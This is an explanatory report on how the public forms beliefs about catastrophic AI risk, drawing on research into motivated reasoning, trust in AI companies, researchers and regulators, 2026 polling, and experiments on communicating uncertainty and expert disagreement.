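Kahan argues that politically motivated reasoning enters when a person chooses a likelihood ratio. She fits the ratio to the views of her group, so the calculation that follows can be correct. The reader who used a ratio of one half might have learned it from watching how companies advertise or picked it up from friends who dislike them. A post by Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project distinguishes this from fitting the ratio to one's existing beliefs. The two should differ on new issues, where people have political loyalties but no real opinion yet, and Kahan offers his nanotechnology experiment as an example. But even someone who has never heard of nanotechnology has beliefs about industry and regulators, and can reasonably use them to judge a new product.

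### What the usual experiments leave open

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change does not show whether people are protecting a conclusion or want the truth but trust different sources. Both can lead to exactly the same behavior.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) makes a similar criticism of two common experimental designs. In "outcome switching", participants read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In "party cues", they read identical information with an endorsement from one party or the other. Even with random assignment, both designs change more than the reader's motive. An unwelcome conclusion is often one the reader already had reason to doubt, and an endorsement from her own party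 may be evidence that a policy serves her aims. Adding Trump's or Sanders's name to a scientist's estimate of AI risk would have the same problem.

The objection applies to a large body of research. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) combined studies in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information with welcome or unwelcome conclusions. The results were consistent with similar bias on both sides. They are good evidence that people judge information by its conclusion, but someone who only wants to be accurate can do that too, like the reader who cut her trust in the scientist from 50% to 22%.

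### Isolating the motive

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoided the problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime, refugees and the scientific consensus on climate change, each time giving a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their figure. The message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and participants judged which.

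Since the participants had called "above" and "below" equally likely, neither message should have changed their trust in the source. But they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their party's position. The effect was clear on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. It appeared again in a new sample a year later.

Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes's rule. Written in odds, it is:

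new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is 1 for a Bayesian, above 1 when the conclusion is welcome, and below 1 when it is unwelcome. If the 9-point gap were centred on 50%, the factor would be about 1.2 for a welcome message and 0.83 for an unwelcome one. With factors of the same size for a warning about AI, the trusting reader would move from 5% to about 20% if she welcomed the warning and to about 15% if she didn't, compared with 17% on the evidence alone. This distortion is small compared with the effect of trusting or distrusting the source. A stronger motive, or many messages that support the same conclusion, could produce a much larger gap.

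People can also favour a group they have only just joined. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, ran two experiments with 1,411 Americans in total. A fake personality test put participants at random on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team (Association for Psychological Science, *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*). They then judged claims, such as that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. People more readily accepted claims that flattered their team. The teams didn't differ in what they already knew, so prior knowledge can't explain this. But favouring your team does no harm when you're guessing anyway, and people might be more careful about a belief that matters to them.

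Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on a different property of Bayesian updating, that the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the final belief. In their first study, participants read arguments about real American ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians supported them. An endorsement from a participant's own party changed voting intentions more than twice as much as an argument in favour. But the endorsement had no more influence when it came before the arguments than when it came after, so there was no sign that party loyalty distorted how people read them. The propositions had supporters and opponents in both parties, so this result may not hold for issues on which the parties are sharply opposed.

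In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

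If the same is true of AI, public advocates, including experts who defend an estimate on podcasts and at public events, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters who occasionally read about the subject. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which covers experiments on Barack Obama's health-care law, also suggests that the situation matters.

### Does skill make people more partisan?

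In an abstract reproduced in the blog post *From the pages of Nature’s Climate Change Journal* (2012), Kahan and his colleagues reported that cultural polarisation over climate change was greatest among people with the most scientific knowledge and technical reasoning ability. If careless reasoning caused the disagreement, careful reasoners should disagree less, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Bounded rationality* explains. Kahan infers that skilled people are better at finding reasons for what their group believes.

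Skill could also widen disagreement without any such motive. The reader who trusted the AI scientist ended at 17%, while the one who took his warning as a sign of the opposite ended at 2.6%. Suppose two less attentive readers share their assumptions but take less from the warning, so that their likelihood ratios are 2 and about 0.71, the square roots of 4 and one half. They end at 9.5% and 3.6%. Careful reading widens the gap from about 6 percentage points to about 15 because it gives more weight to what each reader already assumed about the source.

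Direct tests of Kahan's explanation have given conflicting results. Persson and colleagues failed to replicate the finding that numerical skill magnified bias in the gun-control experiment. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. They measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who scored higher came closer to the benchmark, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. The study wasn't a direct replication because its design differed from Kahan's. The three researchers accept that American surveys tend to show the widest disagreements among the most sophisticated partisans, but this pattern can't show that motivated reasoning causes those disagreements.

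### Tests for AI risk

Researchers could start by measuring trust before anyone hears a warning. They would ask how likely a particular scientist would be to warn of catastrophe if one were coming, and how likely if it weren't, and work out the new estimate that each person's own answers imply. Suppose someone starts at 5% and gives answers that imply a likelihood ratio of 4, but moves only to 7% after the warning. She has acted as though the ratio were:

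(7/93) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 1.4

Shortfalls like this would be evidence of motivated reasoning if they were common only among people whose party dismisses such warnings. *Updating subjective risks in the presence of conflicting information* describes a climate change study that used people's prior beliefs in a similar way to compare Bayesian updating with alarmist learning and ambiguity aversion. A study of AI risk would need a control group that answers twice without hearing a warning, because the probabilities people state are so unstable. Even then, the method would miss any influence that culture had on trust before the study began.

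Researchers also need to vary the conclusion while keeping the source the same, but that can't separate the two accounts unless they know what participants believed beforehand. Thaler's method would avoid this difficulty. Researchers could ask people to estimate what share of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. They would then tell each participant that the true figure was above or below their estimate, and ask them to judge whether the source was reliable.

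Researchers would first need to know which answer each person wanted to hear. Someone who has warned about AI for years might want the estimate to be high because it would vindicate her, or low because she doesn't want a catastrophe. Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* reports wide agreement that a successful test has to manipulate the motive. Little and Nunnari's method could do this for AI. Participants would all read the same evidence about catastrophic risk and then argue an assigned side. Half would learn their side before reading the evidence, and half afterwards.

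Another problem is that some people give their party's answer in a survey without believing it. Paying for correct answers would help with this. If payment shrank the gap between the parties, some of the original answers were probably shows of loyalty. Any remaining gap would suggest sincere beliefs, though these can still come from motivated reasoning. Nobody could collect a payment for correctly predicting extinction, so the questions would have to be about survey results or near-term events. In Little and Nunnari's second study, the effect of arguing was smaller but still present when people earned money for correctly judging whether others would support a proposition.

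Another test is to follow the same people over time. A Bayesian's present estimate already includes what she expects to learn, so she can't expect it to move in a particular direction. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* applies this rule to people who join like-minded groups and whose beliefs then change predictably. For example, a student puts the risk at 5% and is about to join a club of people who worry about AI. If she expects to put it at 20% within a year, she should either raise her estimate now or admit that she expects something other than evidence to change her mind.

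A panel study could ask people where they expect their estimates to be in a year and then check. If they correctly foresaw a drift towards their own group's view, that would count against the standard Bayesian account. A researcher's own prediction wouldn't be enough, because the researcher may know something that panel members don't, such as that a party leader is about to give a speech on AI. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people often foresee such changes and can still be rational, but his argument requires giving up standard Bayesian assumptions. A drift that people foresaw therefore wouldn't by itself show that they were irrational.

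### Origin and truth

Even if such tests showed that a person fears AI only because her friends do, she could still be right. Most people believe that germs cause disease because everyone around them believes it, and few could describe an experiment that shows it.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. But a belief's origin does affect how much weight other people should give it. The reader who went from 5% to 17% did so because she thought the scientist was four times as likely to give the warning if it was true as if it was false. If she learns that he would have given it whatever the evidence, her likelihood ratio becomes 1 and she should return to 5%. She has no reason to go lower unless she thinks he was more likely to give the warning if it was false.

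The same holds for a sceptic who calls the danger imaginary because his colleagues do. If his view doesn't depend on the evidence, it shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk, and learning that it doesn't is no reason to raise that estimate. Nobody can learn how dangerous AI is from why people hold their views on it, but someone who finds that her own belief came from her group has good reason to check it again, and to be less sure of it if she finds no independent support.

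## Does belief follow trust in developers, researchers or regulators?

People who can't check the case for AI catastrophe may rely on their trust in the companies that build AI, the researchers who study it or the officials who regulate it. They could defer to sources they trust and adopt their estimates. Trust could also reassure them, so that they see less danger in AI because they trust whoever is in charge of it, just as airline passengers who trust the safety inspectors worry less about crashing. But people may also trust sources because those sources already agree with them.

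Someone who trusts a company believes what it says (deference) and expects it to manage its technology well (reassurance). When a nuclear operator calls its plant safe, both reduce worry, so their effects are hard to tell apart. When an AI company warns of catastrophe, deference increases worry and reassurance reduces it.

| How trust and belief are related | A person who trusts a company that calls its AI safe | A person who trusts a company that warns of catastrophe |
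|---|---|---|
| Deference | Sees less risk because she believes the company | Sees more risk because she believes the company |
| Reassurance | Sees less risk because she expects good management | Sees less risk because she expects good management |
| Trust follows agreement | Trusts it because she already saw little risk | Trusts it because she already saw a high risk |

If deference and reassurance were equally strong, people who trust a company that warns of catastrophe would be just as afraid as people who don't. Findings about nuclear power and food, where the industry usually defends its product, may therefore not apply to AI.

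### How closely trust goes with perceived risk

*Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines social trust as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, the environment or public health. People tend to place this kind of trust in those who seem to share their values. Confidence, by contrast, rests on past performance. A passenger might board a plane out of confidence, because crashes are rare, or out of social trust, because she thinks the airline's managers care about safety as much as she does. Nobody has a record of managing superhuman AI, so people who rely on an institution to prevent a catastrophe must do so mainly out of social trust.

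Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, surveyed 1,070 mostly young people, who were students in Germany and the Netherlands and online workers in the United States. For each of 33 hazards, ranging from bicycles to nuclear weapons but not including AI, participants rated the risk to their country and their confidence in the authorities regulating it. People with more trust in the authorities saw less risk, but the correlation was only −0.22, so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in perceived risk. The link was much stronger for some hazards than for others.

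Climate change had the highest average risk rating, 6.0 out of 7, and the lowest average trust, 2.6. Distrust of the authorities may make people more worried about climate change. But people who think climate change is very dangerous and see it continuing also have good reason to distrust the authorities responsible for managing it.

Siegrist's review *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) concludes that the importance of trust depends on the hazard and on who is answering. It also notes that most studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect.

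A much larger replication did not support the influential idea that people rely on trust mainly when they know little about a hazard. If that idea were generally true, trust should matter a great deal for AI catastrophe. In the original study, published in 2000, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities went with lower perceived risk only when people felt they lacked knowledge. When Pauer and colleagues repeated the study, they found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The standardised effect of trust was −0.15 among people who felt less knowledgeable than average and −0.18 among those who felt more knowledgeable.

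Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had too little personal control over a hazard. This finding may not apply to AI catastrophe. Ordinary people can't stop a company from building a dangerous system, but the pattern appeared mainly for hazards that people often encounter, and nobody has encountered an AI catastrophe. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs a separate test.

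Pauer and colleagues cite a study in which trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted how people responded to the risk afterwards. Because trust was measured first, the accident can't have caused it. But people who already liked nuclear power may have been both more trusting before the accident and less alarmed after it.

### Cause or consequence?

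Research on genetically modified food suggests that trust can result from people's attitudes more than it causes them. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared two explanations using three sets of British public opinion data. In the "causal chain" account, trust in regulators affects how much risk and benefit people see in modified food, and those perceptions determine whether they accept it. In the "associationist" account, people's answers about risk, benefit and trust all express a general feeling about modified food.

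The results favoured the associationist account, in which trust in regulators reflects how acceptable people find genetically modified food rather than causing them to accept it. *Trust, perceived risk and attitudes toward food technologies* (Eiser, Miles and Frewer, 2002) had raised a similar doubt about the role of trust.

A simple calculation shows how trust can correlate with perceived risk without affecting it. Suppose that liking a technology has a correlation of 0.5 with trust in its regulators and −0.5 with perceived risk, and that trust and perceived risk have no other connection. The correlation between them will then be:

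0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25

This is slightly stronger than the correlation Pauer and colleagues found across their 33 hazards, so their result could arise even if trust had no effect on perceived risk.

The food studies don't establish whether trust shapes beliefs about AI or beliefs shape trust, though. Genetically modified food had been controversial in Britain for years, so many people already had firm opinions about it. Trust could also have shaped those opinions before the surveys were run. Fewer people have firm opinions about human extinction from AI, so a trusted source could have more influence on what people believe about it.

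Some evidence suggests that people defer to sources they trust when they have no firm opinion of their own. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, cite research on conflicting advice during outbreaks of food poisoning. If one source says to avoid cucumbers and another says to avoid sprouts, people tend to follow the source they trust more. On climate change, by contrast, people's existing attitudes and values influence which sources they trust. Deference may therefore be strongest when an issue is new and weaken once people have taken sides. If so, people could defer to scientists when they first hear about AI catastrophe and later choose scientists who share their views.

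### Trust in AI companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not much and 45% none. The Straits Times reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The second question is a weaker measure of trust, because someone could trust a company's leaders and still want them to do more.

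This distrust existed before the September warnings. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes a survey published in August that found Americans aged 18 to 34 suspicious of leading figures in AI. According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), more than two thirds didn't trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman or Nvidia's Jensen Huang to expand the use of AI responsibly.

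Amodei has warned about AI risk, while Huang has blamed "doomers" for the backlash against AI, as Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* recounts. If people trusted whoever shared their fears, worried young people should trust Amodei considerably more than Huang. Most distrusted both men, which suggests that agreement isn't enough to earn trust. But many respondents may not have known what either man thinks, and may have been judging them as bosses of technology companies.

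Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thought public relations couldn't repair it and that "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) also considered distrust central to disputes about risk, and argued that social and technological changes systematically destroy trust. In his research on nuclear energy, bad news reduced people's trust much more than good news increased it. By this account, an AI company could lose more trust from one escaped system than it gains from years of safe operation.

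Prior beliefs may also determine how people interpret the news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, treat the question of whether trust is fragile or lasting as unresolved. Someone who already distrusted OpenAI could see the Hugging Face attack as proof that she was right, while someone who trusted the company could credit it for disclosing what happened.

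It isn't clear that companies or governments should try to raise trust. Bearth and Siegrist criticise treating low trust as a deficit, because this assumes that somebody knows how much risk people ought to perceive, and nobody knows that for AI catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, distrust of AI companies may be sensible, and a campaign that made people more trusting could leave them worse informed.

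### Trust in regulators

Confidence in government regulation of AI has followed party politics. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a February 2026 survey with one from 2024. The table shows the percentage of Americans with little or no confidence in each institution, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Institution and task | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
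|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from Joe Biden, a Democrat, to Donald Trump, a Republican. Doubts about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. This looks like social trust, since people had more confidence in the government when their own party ran it. But Democrats could also have doubts because Trump opposes slowing AI development, and someone who wants strict rules can reasonably expect his administration to regulate less effectively.

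A change of president doesn't directly explain why the parties also moved apart over companies. The national share of people with doubts about companies stayed at 59% only because doubts rose among Democrats by about as much as they fell among Republicans. General concern about AI also rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans over roughly the same period. We would expect this pattern whether distrust caused concern or concern caused distrust. The associationist account fits equally well, because people who had come to dislike AI could have become more negative on every question about it.

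People who doubt the government may still want it to act. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Pew found that 67% had little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If the Quinnipiac and Pew figures applied to the same population, at least 53% of Americans would hold both views.

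Supporting even a weak regulator can be reasonable, because the alternative may be to rely on the companies alone. In a September CBS News poll, people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and wanted companies and government to share the responsibility. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may also have attracted people who want someone other than politicians to set the standards. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI.

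### Trust in researchers

Trust in researchers is harder to separate from trust in companies, because many of the best-known researchers work for companies. Hubinger works at Anthropic, as did the researcher Jacob Coxon until he resigned in September 2026 over the danger from AI. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, and Pew asked about companies and government. Someone who doesn't trust Altman may still trust an engineer who works for him, and may trust that engineer even more if the engineer resigns in protest.

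In many other disputes, people who trust scientists tend to reach the same conclusion. Bearth and Siegrist cite a study in which agricultural advisers with more trust in scientific sources about climate change were more likely to believe in it. Even there, trust may not be the cause of the belief, because advisers who already accept climate change have a reason to trust scientists who report it.

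AI researchers disagree so widely that trusting them in general doesn't settle which estimate to believe. Someone who trusts both Yann LeCun and Evan Hubinger still has to choose between a risk of practically zero and one of more than 10% within a decade. Trusting the typical researcher could even make an ordinary American less worried, since the median participant in the AI Impacts experiment initially gave an estimate well above the 5% that the experiment's text attributed to an expert. A useful survey would therefore ask which researchers people trust, as well as how much they trust researchers in general.

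Such a survey should also check whether people know whom they are rating. *Trust in sources of information about genetically modified food risks* describes a British study in which participants rated several sources, one of which the researchers had invented. An AI survey could include an invented safety institute. If people trusted it as much as a real one, they would probably be responding to the word "safety" rather than to anything the real institute had done.

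### Why do people share the fears of companies they distrust?

In September 2026, some of the least trusted people in American business said that AI was becoming dangerous, and much of the public agreed. After Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. In Politico's poll, which began the next day, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause development, compared with 31% who wanted it to continue, as The Blaze reports. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days later, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said bad.

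The Politico poll asked about the risk from AI, so it doesn't show whether the AI leaders' warnings persuaded people, who can agree with a warning for other reasons. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) nonetheless interprets the result as evidence that most Americans believe the warnings. The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring the warnings' influence by asking about the companies' call for a slowdown. It found that 69% had followed the news about the call, but this doesn't show whether they believed it.

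Deference to trusted company leaders can't explain most of the concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders. Even if everyone in that 24% was concerned, two thirds of the concerned respondents (49 of the 73 percentage points) would be people who didn't express trust. The totals don't show whether distrust and concern are correlated, because they would be the same whether all or none of the people who trust the leaders were concerned.

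#### A warning against the speaker's interest

People can believe a warning from a source they distrust. Someone who thought tobacco companies would lie to protect their profits could still believe them when they admitted that smoking causes cancer. An AI company normally benefits when people think its products are safe, so its warning may be more convincing than the same warning from a campaigner. Some politicians have treated the companies' warnings as expert testimony. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing the technology are clear, "we should be too".

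Voters may not reason this way. In the experiments on scientists and their critics, a critic's vested interest reduced participants' trust in the critic but had little effect on what most of them believed. Speaking against one's own interest might have a stronger effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

After Fukushima, Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, gave similar testimony. She had strongly supported nuclear power, but said she would no longer accept its remaining risk, even though that risk was small. Bearth and Siegrist think that such a statement from a trusted leader helped make nuclear power seem more dangerous, but also that German politicians changed their position partly because they feared losing voters' trust before elections. Merkel's reversal may therefore have served her interests, and critics suspect the same of the AI companies' warnings.

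#### Distrust as a source of fear

The public may also fear AI because it distrusts the companies. People who think reckless executives control a powerful technology have reason to fear it, whatever the executives say. A warning could then add to their fear, because they would believe the danger was real and doubt that the companies could contain it.

This effect could be fairly large and still leave most of the concern unexplained. As a rough guide, if trust and concern in the Quinnipiac poll had the −0.22 correlation that Pauer and colleagues found for other hazards, about 79% of people who distrust the leaders would be concerned about human survival, compared with about 57% of everyone else. If distrust caused that whole difference and everyone came to trust the leaders, concern among Americans would fall from 73% to about 57%.

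The true effect could be smaller, because the correlation was for trust in authorities, not in companies. Pauer and colleagues cite earlier studies of Covid-19, meat consumption and climate change in which trust in authorities predicted some people's views of the risk but trust in industry did not. The effect could also be larger, because people depend more directly on AI developers than on meat producers to prevent a disaster.

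#### Fear that came first

Many people were worried about AI long before September. General concern jumped in 2023, and the largest rises in the 2026 polls came before the summer. These people may have agreed with Amodei because he had adopted a view they already held.

The public's main fear also differs from the danger Coxon emphasised. He wrote that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. If they had simply taken their fears from warnings like Coxon's, we might expect more of them to choose the agents. This is only weak evidence, because people had to pick one danger even if they feared both, and some company warnings are about misuse.

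It is also hard to say how independent the earlier fears were of AI leaders' rhetoric. Futurism argues that AI's bad reputation cannot be separated from that rhetoric, since many of these leaders have talked at length about human extinction. Someone who was already worried in August might have got the idea from Altman in 2023 and forgotten the source.

Politico's polling in other countries doesn't settle this either. In each of six countries, more than half of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% (in Germany) and 51% (in the United Kingdom) supported a pause. These figures make it unlikely that distrust of one particular government is the main cause of this fear. But they come from a single measurement, so they can't show that a panic began in Silicon Valley and spread across the West, as Digi24 describes, or that fear rose at all.

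#### Publicity and regulation

Critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. A company that calls its technology powerful enough to end humanity also tells customers and investors how powerful it is. Warnings may also help companies shape regulation. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that Amodei wants independent audits of companies' safety standards and international cooperation on rules for AI. A large company can afford audits more easily than a new competitor can, and a company already working with officials may influence the rules.

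These motives are more plausible for chief executives than for Coxon, who gave up his job. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that he insisted his warning was not a marketing ploy, though some commentators weren't convinced. A denial is weak evidence, because a marketer would deny it too. Sacrifices are better evidence. A company that warns of disaster but keeps to its release schedule gives up little, whereas a long delay would lose it revenue. Even a delay wouldn't rule out the regulatory motive, since a company might accept a short-term loss in return for rules that hold back its competitors.

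Amodei could both sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and expect regulation to help Anthropic. A listener therefore has to judge whether he would give the same warning if he thought AI was safe.

The polls can't show how many people agree with the critics that the warnings are publicity, because someone who does might stop worrying or might conclude that the companies are reckless enough to advertise a real danger. Pollsters could ask separately whether company leaders believe their own warnings and whether the warnings are true. That would distinguish people who think Amodei is sincere but mistaken from those who think he is insincere but right.

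Earlier fear probably explains most of the concern, because so much of that concern existed before the September warnings. Distrust may have added to it. The warnings could have persuaded some people and made others more willing to admit a worry they already had, but polls that began after the warnings can't show how many people were in either group.

### Changing the messenger

Siegrist recommends experiments that test whether trust changes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. For AI risk, this means attributing the same estimate to different sources. The Harvard event couldn't do this because it had only one main speaker, and everyone who saw the AI Impacts text on expert opinion read the same version.

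Researchers could first measure how much people trust AI companies, university researchers and government officials, and ask them the probability of a catastrophe. A few weeks later, they would tell everyone about an estimate that the probability is 10% by 2100, attributing it at random to a company executive, a university researcher, a government official or nobody. They would then ask for each person's own estimate again.

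If people defer to sources they trust, they would move closer to 10% when the estimate came from one of those sources. If they moved just as far when no source was named, they would be responding to the number itself. The researchers would also ask about trust again at the end, to find out whether people come to trust sources that agree with them. If they do, people who began near 10% should trust the source more than before, and people who began near zero should trust it less.

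Reassurance depends on who manages the danger rather than who describes it, so it needs a separate test. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that a body they trust will inspect every powerful AI system before release, then see whether that half gives lower risk estimates than the other.

It is important to measure people's attitudes before they read a message. If researchers ask about trust only afterwards, they can't tell whether people were persuaded because they trusted the source, or trusted the source because they liked the message. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl measured attitudes first in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, an experiment on the role of trust with 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

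Choosing a messenger for a study is also difficult, because a real person such as Amodei has a reputation and some participants will already know his views. An invented executive avoids this problem, but participants can judge him only by his job. Using both would show whether people respond to the individual or to the kind of institution he represents.

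## Does stating uncertainty and disagreement openly help people judge?

An expert speaking about catastrophic AI risk can admit three kinds of uncertainty, which *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls technical, deficient and consensus uncertainty. She can express technical uncertainty as a numerical range, such as 1% to 20%. Deficient uncertainty means that knowledge is missing, for instance because there are no earlier cases from which to calculate the risk. Consensus uncertainty means that other experts disagree with her.

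Most experiments on openly stating uncertainty or disagreement have measured whether people trust the message or its source. Trust alone doesn't show whether people judge the message well, because they should trust a figure less when the evidence for it is weak.

### Ranges, vague warnings and missing knowledge

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal warnings of uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the effect of each format across all four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with stating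 the figure alone.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A vague warning about uncertainty reduced trust in the number more than three times as much as a range did, and a range hardly affected trust in the source. In the experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

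Later research has mostly had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that giving ranges had little effect on trust in the numbers and none on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. However, most of those studies used invented communicators, and only seven had no major flaws in their methods.

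A range for AI risk would be harder to interpret than one for unemployment, because statisticians can put a range around a best estimate, but AI experts have no agreed best estimate. This may affect readers' trust. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, readers trusted a reported fall in unemployment of "between 17,000 and 215,000" less than a single figure. The same range caused no clear loss of trust when the article also gave the central estimate of 116,000.

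Readers may also overlook how wide a range is. Van der Bles and colleagues showed one group a range four times as wide as another group's and found no clear difference in how uncertain the two groups thought the number was. If people treat AI estimates the same way, "1% to 2%" and "0.1% to 20%" could seem about equally uncertain unless someone explains the difference.

Admitting gaps in knowledge has had mixed effects. In a study of cancer news described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students trusted scientists more, and thought them no less expert, when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their research. But *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* reports that people trusted information less, and relied on it less in decisions, when they learned that its quality was low or uncertain. Explaining why the quality was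 low didn't change this. Both reactions can be sensible, since a reader can trust a scientist more for admitting that her evidence is weak and still rely on it less.

### Admitting disagreement

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the negative effects on belief or credibility came from experiments that portrayed disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence. Gustafson and Rice found no negative effects from ranges and probabilities, and mixed effects from gaps in knowledge.

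Conflict aversion is one possible explanation, but an expert's dissent is also evidence that an estimate is wrong, while a range around the estimate is not. Of the 17 publications that Gustafson and Rice list as finding negative effects of disagreement, seven report only that readers felt less certain or thought scientists were less certain, as they should after reading an accurate report of a real dispute.

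The contrast between disagreement and numerical ranges may also be weaker than the review suggests. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement lowered support for a message by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Neither affected credibility. The effects of disagreement can depend on the topic. In Gustafson and Rice's *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019), disagreement had some negative effects for climate change but none for food labelling or dangerous machinery.

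Many of the experiments in the review were about vaccines or climate change, where experts largely agree on the main facts, so reporting deep disagreement would mislead people. Experts do disagree deeply about AI catastrophe, and a reader who becomes less sure of any single estimate after reading about that disagreement is probably better informed.

Experts could also disclose their values, which may affect how much assurance they demand before calling AI safe. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 494 Americans to rate a scientist who had studied a chemical used in plastics. On a seven-point scale, his rating fell by 0.75 points if he said he valued economic growth and by 0.31 if he said he valued public health. Openness about values may therefore somewhat reduce an expert's credibility, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

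### When experts agree

Consensus messaging tells people how many experts accept a claim, for example that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. It is meant to correct people's idea of what scientists think and thereby change their own beliefs. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a message would give a higher estimate of agreement than about 71% of people who didn't, and would believe the facts more strongly than about 55% of them.

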